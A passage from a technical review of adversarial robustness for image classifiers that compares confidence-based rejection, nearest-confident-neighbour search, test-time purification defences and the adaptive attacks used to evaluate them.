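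$$\tilde{y} = \lambda \cdot \text{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \tfrac{\|\Delta\|_\infty}{\eta}\big)\Big)^{10}$$

Here onehot(*y*) puts all the probability on the true label, and 1/*K* spreads it evenly over the *K* classes. With ten classes, the target probability for the true label is 1 on the clean image, 0.41 after a change of a tenth of the attack radius, and 0.10 after half the radius. The trusted region is therefore very small. Half of each training batch consists of clean images, so the network still has to learn the right labels.

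Stutz and colleagues reason that a network trained to be confident right up to the edge of a ball has no sensible pattern to extend beyond it, whereas an even spread of probabilities is easy to extend. They also give a toy problem in which ordinary adversarial training has to fail. Two points with different labels lie exactly η apart, so the attack can turn each into the other, and the network is trained to give both labels at both points. As a result, it misclassifies the rarer class. CCAT can label both points correctly because it trains the network to have little confidence at a distance of η.

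They chose the confidence threshold so that the network kept 99% of the clean images it labelled correctly. They ran seven attacks, most of which tried to raise the network's confidence in a wrong label, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and took the worst result for each image. They calculated the error rate only over images with at least one version whose confidence was above the threshold.

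On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ attacks used in training, CCAT had an error of 68.4%, slightly worse than the 62.7% for comparable adversarial training with a threshold. On ℓ2 attacks of radius 2, which neither network was trained on, CCAT's error was far lower, at 52.2% against 98.4%. Its clean error after rejection was also lower, at 6.7% against 15.5%.

The SVHN tests suggest that these errors are too low. Against adversarial training, the best single attack run among 84 produced an error of 52.1%, close to the 56.0% from all runs together. Against CCAT, the best single run produced 23.6% and all runs together 39.1%. If extra runs keep finding new failures, more runs or a better attack would probably find others.

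### Learning how far to trust the confidence

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, tried to correct the confidence score itself. They started from the true confidence, which is the probability that the network gives to the true label. When the top label has a probability above 1/2, the true confidence is above 1/2 if that label is right and below 1/2 if it is wrong, because the other labels share the remaining probability. Rejecting inputs with a true confidence below 1/2 would therefore separate right from wrong predictions perfectly in these cases, but computing the true confidence requires knowing the true label.

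The network estimates the true confidence by multiplying its ordinary confidence *c* by a number *A* between 0 and 1, which a small additional branch outputs. The product is called the rectified confidence, and an extra term in the training loss pulls it towards the true confidence on attacked images. The ideal *A* is 1 when the prediction is right and at most (1 − *c*)/*c* when it is wrong.

Suppose that *A* is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and that *c* is above 1/(2 − ξ). For a right prediction, the rectified confidence is at least *c*(1 − ξ/2), which is above 1/2. For a wrong one, it is at most 1 − *c* + *c*ξ/2 = 1 − *c*(1 − ξ/2), which is below 1/2. So if *A* is always within 0.1 of its ideal value, a threshold of 1/2 separates right predictions from wrong ones for every input with confidence above 0.56.

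The theorem depends on the accuracy of *A*, which nobody can check on a new input, and an attacker can look for inputs where *A* is badly wrong. The measured benefit of rectified confidence was small. With thresholds that keep 95% of correct predictions, accuracy on accepted inputs under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 was 57.3% for ordinary confidence and 58.2% for rectified confidence. *ATRO* (2020), an earlier method that trains the classifier and a rejection function together against attacks, reached 36.0% in the same comparison.

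Pang and colleagues also designed attacks on the classifier and the rejection score together, and report that their method still outperformed the alternatives. In one test, fooling the classifier alone took an average ℓ2 change of 0.87, while fooling both took 3.28. But the second attack had to raise the rejection score above the median for the training images. A threshold at that median would reject about half of those images, so an attacker facing a realistic threshold should need a smaller change.

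In their results, accuracy on accepted inputs also depended heavily on the choice of attack. It was 84.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and 56.2% under an attack that aimed at each wrong label in turn. AutoAttack tries only to change the label, and it returns the original photograph if it fails, so a rejection rule only has to separate barely misclassified images from clean ones, which is easy.

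The same caution applies to the evidence-based training of Sournac and colleagues, who also relied on AutoAttack. They also tested their method with parts removed or replaced. Replacing their special training attack with an ordinary cross-entropy attack improved the rejection score slightly, from 6.67 to 6.38 (lower is better), at nearly the same accuracy. Replacing the evidence-based loss on clean images with cross-entropy worsened the score to 7.88. Without the term that keeps the evidence stable under attack, average accuracy fell from 71.5% to 20.1%. The gain evidently comes from what the network learns to output, rather than from a special attack on its uncertainty.

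### Rejecting inputs close to a decision boundary

Chen and colleagues instead reject an input if a small perturbation changes its predicted label. Their method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), runs PGD inside a small ball around the received input and compares the model's label at the end point with its label for the input. The ball's radius *r*, about 1.4/255 on CIFAR-10, is the largest that rejects no more than about 5% of correctly labelled clean images. The base model can be any adversarially trained network.

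If the search is perfect, an attacker has to move an input across the decision boundary and more than *r* beyond it to get a wrong label accepted, but only has to bring it within *r* of the boundary to get it rejected. With an attack radius of 8/255 and *r* = 2/255, an attacker can change the base model's label for an image 6/255 from the boundary, but the detector will reject every version with a wrong label because none is more than 2/255 past the boundary. Causing a rejection takes a change of at least 4/255. A larger *r* would stop more wrong labels but make rejections easier to force.

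Running PGD inside a defence can make an attacker's gradients unreliable, so Chen and colleagues attacked the defence using a smooth approximation of the PGD search. Their strongest attack looks for an input where a wrong label has high probability both at the input and at the point where the defence's search ends. For a base model with standard adversarial training, robust accuracy with detection was 60.7% under AutoAttack, 57.4% under this attack and 56.7% under all attacks combined.

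They ran adaptive attacks on the other methods too, which gives the best available comparison. Every method rejects about 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 images it labels correctly. In the second column of results, the attacker also succeeds by forcing a rejection with a change of at most a tenth of the attack radius.

| Method | Robust accuracy with detection, 8/255 | Same, tiny-change rejections count as failures | Robust accuracy with detection, 16/255 |
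|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 49.9% | 10.5% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| CCAT | 27.7% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Rectified confidence | 48.8% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 56.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES, CPR | 57.1% | 57.1% | 21.9% |

Neither CCAT nor rectified confidence beat a plain threshold at a radius of 8/255. Chen and colleagues attribute CCAT's poor result to attacks stronger than those in its original tests. CPR gained about seven percentage points, but each prediction takes ten extra forward and backward passes. At 16/255, twice the training radius, every method failed on more than three quarters of the images.

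### Attacks that force rejections

CCAT scores zero in the middle column against attackers who lower the confidence on a harmless input until the system refuses to answer, which doesn't require a wrong label. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) calls this the under-confidence attack and classes it as a threat to a system's availability, since operators will stop using a system that marks everything as unreliable. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, give the example of a hospital that has to order needless tests. An attacker can cause this without knowing the right diagnosis.

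Ledda and colleagues use PGD with a different goal, pushing the network's output towards equal probabilities for all classes. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) also requires the predicted label to stay the same, so checking accuracy would not reveal the attack. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) adapts the idea to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. The attacker alters the connections between nodes to narrow the gap between the two most probable labels.

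Tramèr's definition doesn't penalise these attacks, because it counts rejections of altered inputs as successes. Chen and colleagues therefore plot robustness as a curve. For each fraction of the attack radius, they count any rejection within that fraction, or any wrong label within the full radius, as a failure. At a fraction of 0, the curve gives robust accuracy with detection, and at 1, every rejection under attack counts as a failure.

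On MNIST, CCAT rejected 1.8% of clean test inputs and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. But for 99.3% of the digits, a change of at most 0.02, or 5 steps out of 255, could force a rejection. This happens because CCAT is trained to give low confidence a short distance from every image. The trusted-region proposal of Wu and colleagues would carry the same risk just outside the trusted region.

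CPR is vulnerable to larger changes. With a TRADES base model on MNIST, its robust accuracy with detection was 95.8% under the strongest single attack at a radius of 0.3. When every rejection within that radius counted as a failure, this accuracy fell to 0.4%.

An attacker who knows the true labels can do more damage by lowering confidence on right answers and raising it on wrong ones. Galil and El-Yaniv did this in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) with a single gradient step, which they halved repeatedly if it changed the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, they attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide what to reject. With each pixel changed by at most 0.005 (an ℓ∞ limit equal to about 1.3 on the 0–255 scale), the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.67% to 8.29%. The network still accepted 77.8% of inputs and its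 overall accuracy stayed at 93.5%, so nearly all of its mistakes were now among the accepted answers. The attack also worked on an ImageNet network without access to its weights, where gradients from other models raised the error rate, averaged over all thresholds, from 6.9% to 18.5% at the same limit.

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training helps. Galil and El-Yaniv tested an adversarially trained model and concluded that the training gives no significant protection. Ledda and colleagues argue that it does, based on theory and tests on 23 robust models. With two classes, the network is most uncertain at the decision boundary, so a network whose label is hard to change is also hard to make completely unsure. However, a rule with *p* = 0.9 rejects an input long before its confidence falls to 0.5, so the argument applies much better to a low threshold than to a high one.

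The second part of their theory concerns attacks that raise confidence. They show that adversarial training pulls a two-class network's best output towards 1/2. If the true probability of a label is 0.95 and an attack can shift the network's output by 0.2, the best output is 0.95 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.77. An attacker must then raise the output by more to reach high confidence. But clean images also become more likely to be rejected, and a defender with a threshold of 0.9 would reject this one even without an attack.

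The comparison by Chen and colleagues supports the more favourable view for low thresholds and very small changes. With a threshold that rejected 5% of correctly labelled clean images, adversarial training lost only 0.1 percentage points when rejections forced by changes within a tenth of the attack radius counted as failures. A threshold of 0.99 on the network that Wu and colleagues tested would be much more exposed to forced rejections, because it already rejects about a quarter of clean images, and others must have confidence only slightly above it.

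A system's owner can also abuse the option to reject inputs. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) proves that a network's weights can be set to change its confidence at chosen points without affecting its other outputs, and describes a practical way to lower confidence throughout a chosen region while keeping the labels correct. A lender, for instance, could make its model unsure about applicants from one district and present the refusals as caution. Robustness to altered inputs doesn't prevent this, because the applicants' data are unaltered and the false uncertainty is built into the model.

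## Searching for a highly confident point near the input

Highly Confident Near Neighbor (HCNN), the second proposal of Wu and colleagues, tries to recover the right label instead of rejecting the input. Rejection leaves someone else to supply the answer, which is what some attackers want. HCNN searches a small ball around the received input for a point where the base model is more confident, and returns the model's label for that point. If an attacker has pushed an image only a short way into the wrong region, the ball may still contain a point that the model labels confidently and correctly.

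### Three versions of the search

Let $x$ be the received input and ξ the search radius. HCNN chooses the point

$$\text{HCNN}_\xi(x) = \arg\max_{z:\;\|z-x\|\le\xi}\Big(\max_i F(z)_i - \lambda\,|z-x|\Big)$$

The first term is the model's confidence at a candidate point $z$. The second term subtracts λ times the distance from the received input to $z$, where λ is zero or more. The norm used for this distance can differ from the norm that defines the ball. For example, if both are ℓ∞, λ is 10 and the search radius is 0.015, the penalty at the edge of the ball is 0.15. A point there with confidence 0.95 scores 0.80, so the received input scores higher if the model's confidence in it is above 0.80.

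There are two variants:

- *Most Confident Neighbor* (MCN) sets λ to zero. It takes the most confident point in the ball, however far that is from the input.
- *Nearest Confident Neighbor* (NCN) fixes a confidence *p* and takes the closest point in the ball that reaches it. If no point does, the definition gives no result, and the system would have to reject the input or fall back on the base model's label.

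The distance penalty stops the search from moving harmless inputs further than necessary. But it also helps the attacker, because most of the points closest to an adversarial input share its wrong label.

### The algorithm and its cost

HCNN works in three steps:

1. For each label $l$, run a gradient search inside the ball for the point $z^{(l)}$ with the highest value of $F(z)_l - \lambda|z-x|$.
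2. Compare these values across the labels and keep the point with the highest one.
3. Give that point to the base model and return the model's label.

The separate searches matter because a single search for high confidence would usually move towards the label that already has the highest confidence. On an adversarial input that label is wrong, so the search would find a point with even higher confidence in the wrong label. Searching for every label could also find a nearby point with high confidence in the true one.

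Each search is the same computation as a targeted attack, which also changes an image to raise the probability of a chosen label. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest using existing attacks, such as PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack, for the search.

The computation needed grows with the number of labels. Wu and colleagues ran 500 steps for each of the ten labels in their CIFAR-10 test, or 5,000 forward and backward passes per input, while the base model alone needs one forward pass. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same settings would take 500,000 steps per input.

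To reduce this, they suggest a single search that minimises the entropy of the model's output:

$$H(F(z)) = -\sum_i F(z)_i \log F(z)_i$$

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and it is highest when all labels are equally probable. With two labels, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. Wu and colleagues also mention the Rényi entropies, a family of alternatives with a parameter α. As α grows, the Rényi entropy approaches minus the logarithm of the confidence, so minimising it comes closer to MCN's goal.

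The shortcut tends to favour the label that starts ahead, a serious weakness that the published experiments don't test. With two labels, the entropy depends only on the probability of the leading one, so every small step that lowers the entropy raises that probability. For example, an adversarial input that the model labels "truck" with a confidence of 0.6 moves towards a more confident "truck". With more labels, the lead can change during the search, but the tendency remains.

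### When the search finds the right label

The separation bound limits how many images have a confident mistake within the separation radius δ, so the search is only safe if it stays inside that radius. Suppose that an attacker moves a clean image $x$ to $x'$, at most η away, and the search then moves from $x'$ to $z$, at most ξ further. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|z - x\| \;\le\; \|z - x'\| + \|x' - x\| \;\le\; \xi + \eta$$

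The defender therefore needs δ ≥ η + ξ, with all three radii in the same norm.

MCN then gives the right answer for $x'$ under two conditions:

- no wrong label reaches a probability of *p* anywhere within δ of the clean image;
- the true label reaches *p* somewhere within ξ of $x'$.

By the second condition, the search ball contains a point with a confidence of at least *p*. MCN returns the most confident point in the ball, so the point it returns also has a confidence of at least *p*. That point lies within δ of the clean image, where no wrong label can have a confidence of *p* or more, so its label must be the true one.

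The same argument works for NCN at the same *p*, because every point in the ball with confidence of at least *p* has the true label. It fails for HCNN with λ above zero, because a closer point with a wrong label and lower confidence may get the best score.

The search can also widen the gap in probability between the right and wrong labels. If the true label has a probability of at least *p* at the chosen point, the wrong labels total at most 1 − *p*. For *p* = 0.9, the base model might give a wrong label a probability of 0.89 near a clean image, but after the search no wrong label gets more than 0.1. However, this stronger property holds only within η of the image, not within the larger δ.

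The second condition is easy to meet if ξ is at least η and the model labels the clean image correctly with a confidence of at least *p*. The clean image itself is then within ξ of the attacked one and supplies the confident point. But δ now has to be at least 2η, so a model whose confidence is reliable up to 0.03 can support this defence only against attacks of up to 0.015. (Tramèr's general theorem about detectors, which comes later, involves the same factor of two.)

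In a one-dimensional example at this limit, the clean image is at 0, where the true label has a probability of 0.95, and no wrong label reaches 0.9 within the separation radius of 0.03. An attack moves the image to 0.015. A search radius of 0.015 then covers the interval from 0 to 0.03. This interval includes the clean image and stays within the separation radius, so MCN returns the true label.

Now suppose the attack moves the image to 0.020. The search covers 0.005 to 0.035, which leaves out the clean image and includes points beyond 0.030, where the separation property no longer applies. If the true label peaks at 0.95 at 0.005 and a wrong label reaches 0.99 at 0.034, MCN returns the wrong label. Penalizing distance would not help, because the wrong point is closer to the received input (0.014) than the right one (0.015). Increasing the search radius to 0.020 would bring the clean image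 back into range but would also extend the search to 0.040.

The rejection experiments on the Mądry network give a rough idea of how many images meet both conditions when the clean image is the confident point. For η = ξ = 0.010, the separation radius has to be 0.020. At that radius and *p* = 0.95, the attack found a confident mistake near 9% of the correctly labelled images, and 85.7% of clean images were confident enough. The proof can therefore cover at most 85.7% of these images, and fewer at the other two thresholds tested. Yet the base model alone kept the right label on 89% of images under attacks of size 0.010.

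For η = ξ = 0.015, the highest ceiling is 76.5%, compared with 86% for the base model alone. At the thresholds in those experiments, the proof therefore covers fewer images than the base model seems to classify correctly. The search may still succeed where the proof doesn't apply, for example if the true label reaches *p* at a point other than the clean image.

### The test on 9,000 attacked inputs

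Wu and colleagues tested MCN, the version with no distance penalty, on the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They drew 1,000 test images that the network labelled correctly. For each image and each of its nine wrong labels, they ran 1,000 steps of PGD to make the network as confident as possible in that label. The network still labelled most of the resulting 9,000 attacked inputs correctly, but with less confidence. They then ran MCN on all 9,000, with a search radius equal to the attack radius.

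| | η = ξ = 0.010 | η = ξ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the search | 352 | 469 |
| Wrong before, right after | 94 | 114 |
| Right before, wrong after | 27 | 20 |
| Wrong after the search | 285 | 375 |

The search reduced the number of errors by 19% at a radius of 0.010 and by 20% at 0.015. It rarely made a correct label wrong, doing so for 27 of 8,648 inputs at the smaller radius and 20 of 8,531 at the larger. But it corrected only about a quarter of the labels that the attack had changed.

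In all 258 failures to correct a label at 0.010, the clean image was inside the search ball, so a perfect search for the true label would have found a point where the base model was at least as confident in that label as on the clean image. MCN still preferred a wrong label. If the search for the true label did not fall short, each of these images has a point within 0.020 where a wrong label is at least as probable as the true label is on the clean image. A better search routine would not then correct these errors, because they come from the base model's confidence in wrong labels.

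#### The top-two figure

Wu and colleagues emphasize another result more, which they got by ranking the ten points from the ten searches by the model's confidence. One of the top two points had the correct label for 99.44% of inputs at 0.010 and 98.94% at 0.015. A classifier has to return one label, and the ranking doesn't show which of the two is right, so these figures don't measure a defence's accuracy. With one label per input, MCN was right on 96.8% of inputs at 0.010, compared with 96.1% for the base model without the search.

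Most of the 99.44% also comes from inputs on which the attack failed. Among the 352 inputs whose label the attack changed, the top two labels included the correct one 302 times, or 86%. The search may contribute little even to this result, because an attack that raises one wrong label above the true one often leaves the true label in second place. The base model's own top two might do about as well, but the paper doesn't report that figure.

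#### Why the counts don't give robust accuracy

The test uses each image nine times, once for each wrong label, but an attacker needs only one success per image. The 285 remaining errors could come from as few as 32 images or as many as 285, so robust accuracy on these 1,000 images could be anywhere from 71.5% to 96.8%, even if no better attack exists. For the base model, which made 352 errors, the range is 64.8% to 96.0%.

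The rejection test suggests where the base model falls in its range. In that test, 11% of images had a wrong prediction at the same radius, so the 352 errors probably came from around 110 images, or about three per image. MCN makes such an image robust only if it corrects all three errors. If each correction were independent, with a 27% probability, this would happen for only 2% of these images. Corrections on the same image are probably related, so the true share should be higher, but robust accuracy could still rise by much less than the 19% drop in errors.

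#### What an adaptive attack would look like

The attack in this test tried to make the base model confident in a wrong label at the attacked input. This attack is harder for a confidence-based defence to resist than ordinary PGD, and Wu and colleagues chose it because they recognised that HCNN might mask gradients. But the defence classifies the point where its search ends rather than the attacked input, and the attack took no account of that search.

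An attacker who knows about MCN could exploit the size of the combined radius. Suppose they find a point $x + \Delta$ that the model confidently misclassifies, where $\Delta$ changes no pixel value by more than 0.030. They could then submit the halfway point $x + \Delta/2$, which is within an attack radius of 0.015. With a search radius of 0.015, the defender's ball around this input contains both the clean image and the misclassified point, and MCN returns whichever label reaches the higher probability.

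For 16% of correctly labelled images, the rejection test found a point within 0.030 where a wrong label had a probability of at least 0.99, so the attack would have plenty of candidates. It would not succeed on all of them, since the true label's probability may also get close to 1 somewhere in the ball. A stronger version would adjust the submitted point to widen the gap between the highest probability of a wrong label in the ball and the highest probability of the true label.

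There seems to be no published adaptive test of HCNN. The best available evidence comes from attacks on defences that search in a similar way.

### Similar defences under adaptive attack

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined nine defences that run an optimisation on each input before classifying it, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. HCNN was not among the nine or the 14 others the paper lists, but two of the nine closely resemble MCN.

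#### Anti-adversary

*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) proposed a layer that goes in front of a trained classifier. The layer takes the label the classifier gives the input, changes the input in two gradient steps to make the classifier more confident in that label, and classifies the result. This is like MCN, but it searches for only one of the ten labels and has no search radius. Each step changes pixel values by 0.15, so two steps can change a value by 0.30, nearly ten times the attack radius of 8/255.

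Anti-adversary increases the model's confidence in the label it first predicts for an input, so it cannot correct a wrong label. Yet Alfarra and colleagues reported that it raised the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model under AutoAttack from 60.5% to 79.2%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

Croce and colleagues attribute this gain to gradient masking. After the two steps, the model is highly confident almost everywhere, so the loss is nearly flat and its gradient gives an attack little guidance. This also obstructs black-box attacks that use the model's probabilities. On an ordinarily trained network, one such attack reduced accuracy to 4.8% without the layer and to 72.7% with it. But the layer keeps the base model's decisions, so an attacker could run the attack on an unprotected copy and submit the resulting images.

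Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged that any input that fools the base model also fools the defended one. They considered an attacker who knows enough to exploit this the least realistic case, and argued that the layer was still worth having against black-box attacks.

Croce and colleagues showed that the layer fails even there. They ran RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label and so doesn't depend on the loss. With 10,000 queries per image, it reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the layer. Alfarra and colleagues had tried an attack of this kind and measured 86.0% in both cases, close to the clean accuracy of 88%. Their attack probably had too few steps or the wrong settings.

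Croce and colleagues then made adversarial inputs using the base model and passed them to the defended one, which lowered accuracy to 63.7% for both. This figure is probably still too high, because AutoAttack had already reduced the base model's accuracy to 60.5%, and the defended model inherits those mistakes.

#### Hedge Defense

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, a different team from the one behind HCNN, proposed a search that doesn't simply reinforce the current label. Their method, Hedge Defense, starts from a random point within 8/255 of the received input and takes 20 steps to increase the sum of the losses for all $C$ classes:

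$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} -\log F(z)_c \;=\; C \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(u \,\|\, F(z)\big) + C\log C$$

Here $u$ gives every class the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Hedge Defense therefore looks for a nearby point where the model's output is far from even. MCN also avoids even outputs, but the two objectives can favour different points. With three classes, an output of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has a summed loss of 6.1, while 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001 has a summed loss of 8.3. MCN would choose the first output and Hedge Defense the second, because nearly ruling out one label raises the sum more than deciding between the other two.

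The argument for Hedge Defense is that adversarial training makes the true label's loss change slowly near an image, while the losses for wrong labels still change quickly. An attack on all labels at once should therefore raise the wrong labels' losses more. Wu, Pan and colleagues tested part of this on a network trained with TRADES. PGD fooled it on 2,908 images. When they attacked those wrong predictions, 2,889 changed again, and 1,928 of these returned to the true label. The second attack changed only 2,551 of the 5,584 predictions that had stayed correct after the first.

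These results suggest that a point with the right label often lies close to an adversarial input, which HCNN also needs. They don't show that the model is more confident at that point than at nearby points with the wrong label.

In their main tests, Wu, Pan and colleagues attacked the base model alone and then applied Hedge Defense to the attacked images. Under the worst of nine attacks for each image, the defence raised one base model's accuracy from 63.2% to 65.7%. They also attacked the complete defence, using a different base model, which removed only 0.6 of the 3.2 percentage points of accuracy that the defence had added. This attack used a single random start at each step, so its gradients were noisy.

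Croce and colleagues wrote their own version of the defence and attacked it in two ways. The first attack followed the original protocol and used only the base model. The second targeted the defence as well. At each attack step, they ran the defence's search for only five steps, computed the gradient at the search's endpoint, and used it to update the attacked image as if the search had left the image unchanged. They averaged the gradients over four random starts to reduce noise. The final test used the full 20-step search.

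| Base model alone | With Hedge Defense, attack made on the base model | With Hedge Defense, worse of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

Each row is a different base model. The defence seemed to add 3 to 9 percentage points when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker took it into account, the defence added nothing to two of the models and made the strongest one slightly worse.

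The original tests also favoured the defence because AutoAttack returns the clean photograph when it fails, so many of the "attacked" images were unmodified. In the new tests, keeping this behaviour gave an accuracy of 69.2%. Using the altered images from failed attacks instead reduced it to 65.9%, because some images that had not quite fooled the base model fooled it after the search moved them.

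#### The other defences in the evaluation

Seven of the nine defences change the input, and the other two change the network's internal state. The results for these seven, on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, were:

| Defence | How it changes the input | Running time compared with the base model | Reported robust accuracy | Measured by Croce and colleagues | Base model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
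| Anti-adversary | Raises confidence in the current label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Hedge Defense | Raises the summed loss for all labels | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| AID-purifier | Makes a second network less likely to call it adversarial | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive purification | Makes the features of altered copies consistent | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Label-consistency purification | Makes the predictions for two altered copies agree | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
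| ATLD+ | Takes one step towards what a second network considers clean | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Adaptive denoising | Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

None of the defences improved on a base model that was already robust. Those with a fragile base model gained some robustness, but the best, at 33.7%, was still far less robust than an ordinary adversarially trained network.

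The attack on label-consistency purification is also relevant to HCNN. The purification search takes several steps, and an attacker who computes the gradient from only the final image gets a poor one. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images, which pushed the whole search path towards a wrong label.

The 9,000-input test of MCN used the same protocol as the middle column of the Hedge Defense table, in which the attack ignores the search. The improvement is about as large as the gains that later vanished, so it is weak evidence that MCN makes a model more robust. MCN may still work, since it can correct labels, unlike Anti-adversary, and searches for each label separately, unlike Hedge Defense. An attacker would also have to deal with ten searches of 500 steps, so a thorough test would take a lot of computation, but that doesn't make the defence secure.

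### Moving inputs with generative models

Recent work mostly uses a generative model, rather than the classifier's confidence, to decide how to move an input. This is called *purification*, and the model is usually a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. A standard purifier adds random noise to the image to drown out the attacker's change, removes the noise with the diffusion model in many small steps, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier.

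These purifiers are hard to test for the same reasons as HCNN, and their randomness adds to the difficulty. When computing gradients, early evaluations often treated the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, as in the attack on Hedge Defense. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation is reasonable for blurring or JPEG compression, which barely change an image, but works badly for diffusion purifiers. They make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the approximate gradient no longer matches what the purifier does.

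More complete attacks have produced much lower figures. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 46.8% for attacks that use the full gradient and average it over the random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) ran 100 steps of such an attack at 8/255 on 64 correctly classified images, which reduced accuracy to 14.1%, or nine images. An attack that needed less computation, because it used a separate network to approximate the purifier's gradient, had left accuracy at 69%. The stronger attack took two days on two high-end graphics processors. The gap between the two attacks is far too large to be chance, even with a sample of only 64 images.

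*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that they rarely reverse the attacker's change. More often they smooth it into a consistent shift in some direction. The classifier may then give the right label, but for an image that differs from the original. These results are evidence against the manifold picture of purification, in which the purifier returns an adversarial image to where it came from.

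#### Purification as a search

Some newer purifiers are closer to HCNN because they optimise the input directly. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, start from the received image and repeatedly move it towards a target made from two denoised versions. One version comes from adding a little noise, $u_f$, and keeps fine detail but may also keep the attacker's change. The other comes from adding more noise, $u_c$, and removes more of that change along with some detail. The target is

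$$u_\gamma = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

The target moves from the coarse version at γ = 0 to the fine version at γ = 1. The best setting against ℓ∞ attacks was γ = 1.5, which goes past the fine version and exaggerates the detail missing from the coarse one. At γ = 3, robust accuracy fell from 87.0% to 55.8%.

TARO reached 88.3% robust accuracy at 8/255 with an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 0% without purification. But the attack approximated the gradient of the whole search with a single step. When Wesego and Rooshenas passed gradients through the full search and used AutoAttack, accuracy was 71.1% on 128 images, a drop well beyond sampling error.

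A variant that adds a learned model of typical adversarial changes was more robust, with 86.9% accuracy under the simpler attack and 87.5% under the stricter one. Both figures are well above the 75.3% of the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench, although the attacks differ and the sample is small. The result would be a large advance if it holds under attacks by other researchers. The variant also kept 90.1% accuracy on 64 images under DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes and reduced a standard diffusion purifier to 0%. DiffBreak doesn't limit the norm of its changes, so this is only weak evidence of robustness at 8/255.

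#### Searches built on CLIP

Other researchers have applied the idea to CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns both into lists of numbers called embeddings, and classifies an image by finding the class description whose embedding is most similar to the image's.

In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) move the image's embedding instead of its pixels. One version makes it more similar to the embedding of the unfinished phrase "a photo of a", on the theory that natural images are closer to this phrase than adversarial ones are. They reported a robust accuracy of 91.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier method. They tested the method with AutoAttack, which they describe as the strongest adaptive attack, but Croce and colleagues warn that AutoAttack was not designed for defences that optimise each input. An attack aimed at the purification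 itself might therefore reduce the accuracy.

Like HCNN, *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) searches among near neighbours of the received image, but it looks within 4/255 for the change that moves the image's embedding furthest from where it started. An attacked image may sit in a false but stable position, and the search tries to push it out. The method doesn't use confidence, so it doesn't need to know the classes in advance.

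*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), which develops this approach further, notes that existing test-time defences, including Hedge Defense, remain vulnerable to attacks designed against them. Tests in this area often omit such attacks. For example, *Beyond False Stability* (2026) proposes a rule for deciding when a CLIP defence should change the input, and tests it using PGD attacks on the undefended model. The paper argues that this is realistic because an attacker can download the public CLIP model without knowing what a particular service has added to it. This is true of some attackers, but it makes the defence rely on secrecy, contrary to Kerckhoffs' principle.

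## Comparing an input with its nearest training examples: deep k-nearest neighbours

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) presented DkNN, which compares the unchanged input with the training data, whereas HCNN and the purifiers change the input before classifying it. DkNN finds the training images that the base model processes most like the input, then uses their labels to make a prediction and to score how well the training data support it. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) still lists DkNN first among detectors that use a network's intermediate layers.

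The method relies on the way an attack's effect grows from layer to layer of a network. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, its features. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours, and later ones to larger parts of objects. If an altered photograph of a cat ends up with the label "dog", its features must have changed from resembling those of cats to resembling those of dogs somewhere between the first layer and the last. Papernot and McDaniel expected the nearest training examples to such an image to be cats in the early layers and dogs in the late ones, whereas an ordinary image should have neighbours of one kind throughout.

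### Finding neighbours in every layer

To prepare, the defender runs every training image through the trained network and stores each layer's output with the image's label. The network needs no retraining, but the stored outputs take up a lot of space. The four layers of the MNIST network that Papernot and McDaniel used output about 16,000 numbers per image in total, or nearly a billion for 60,000 training images.

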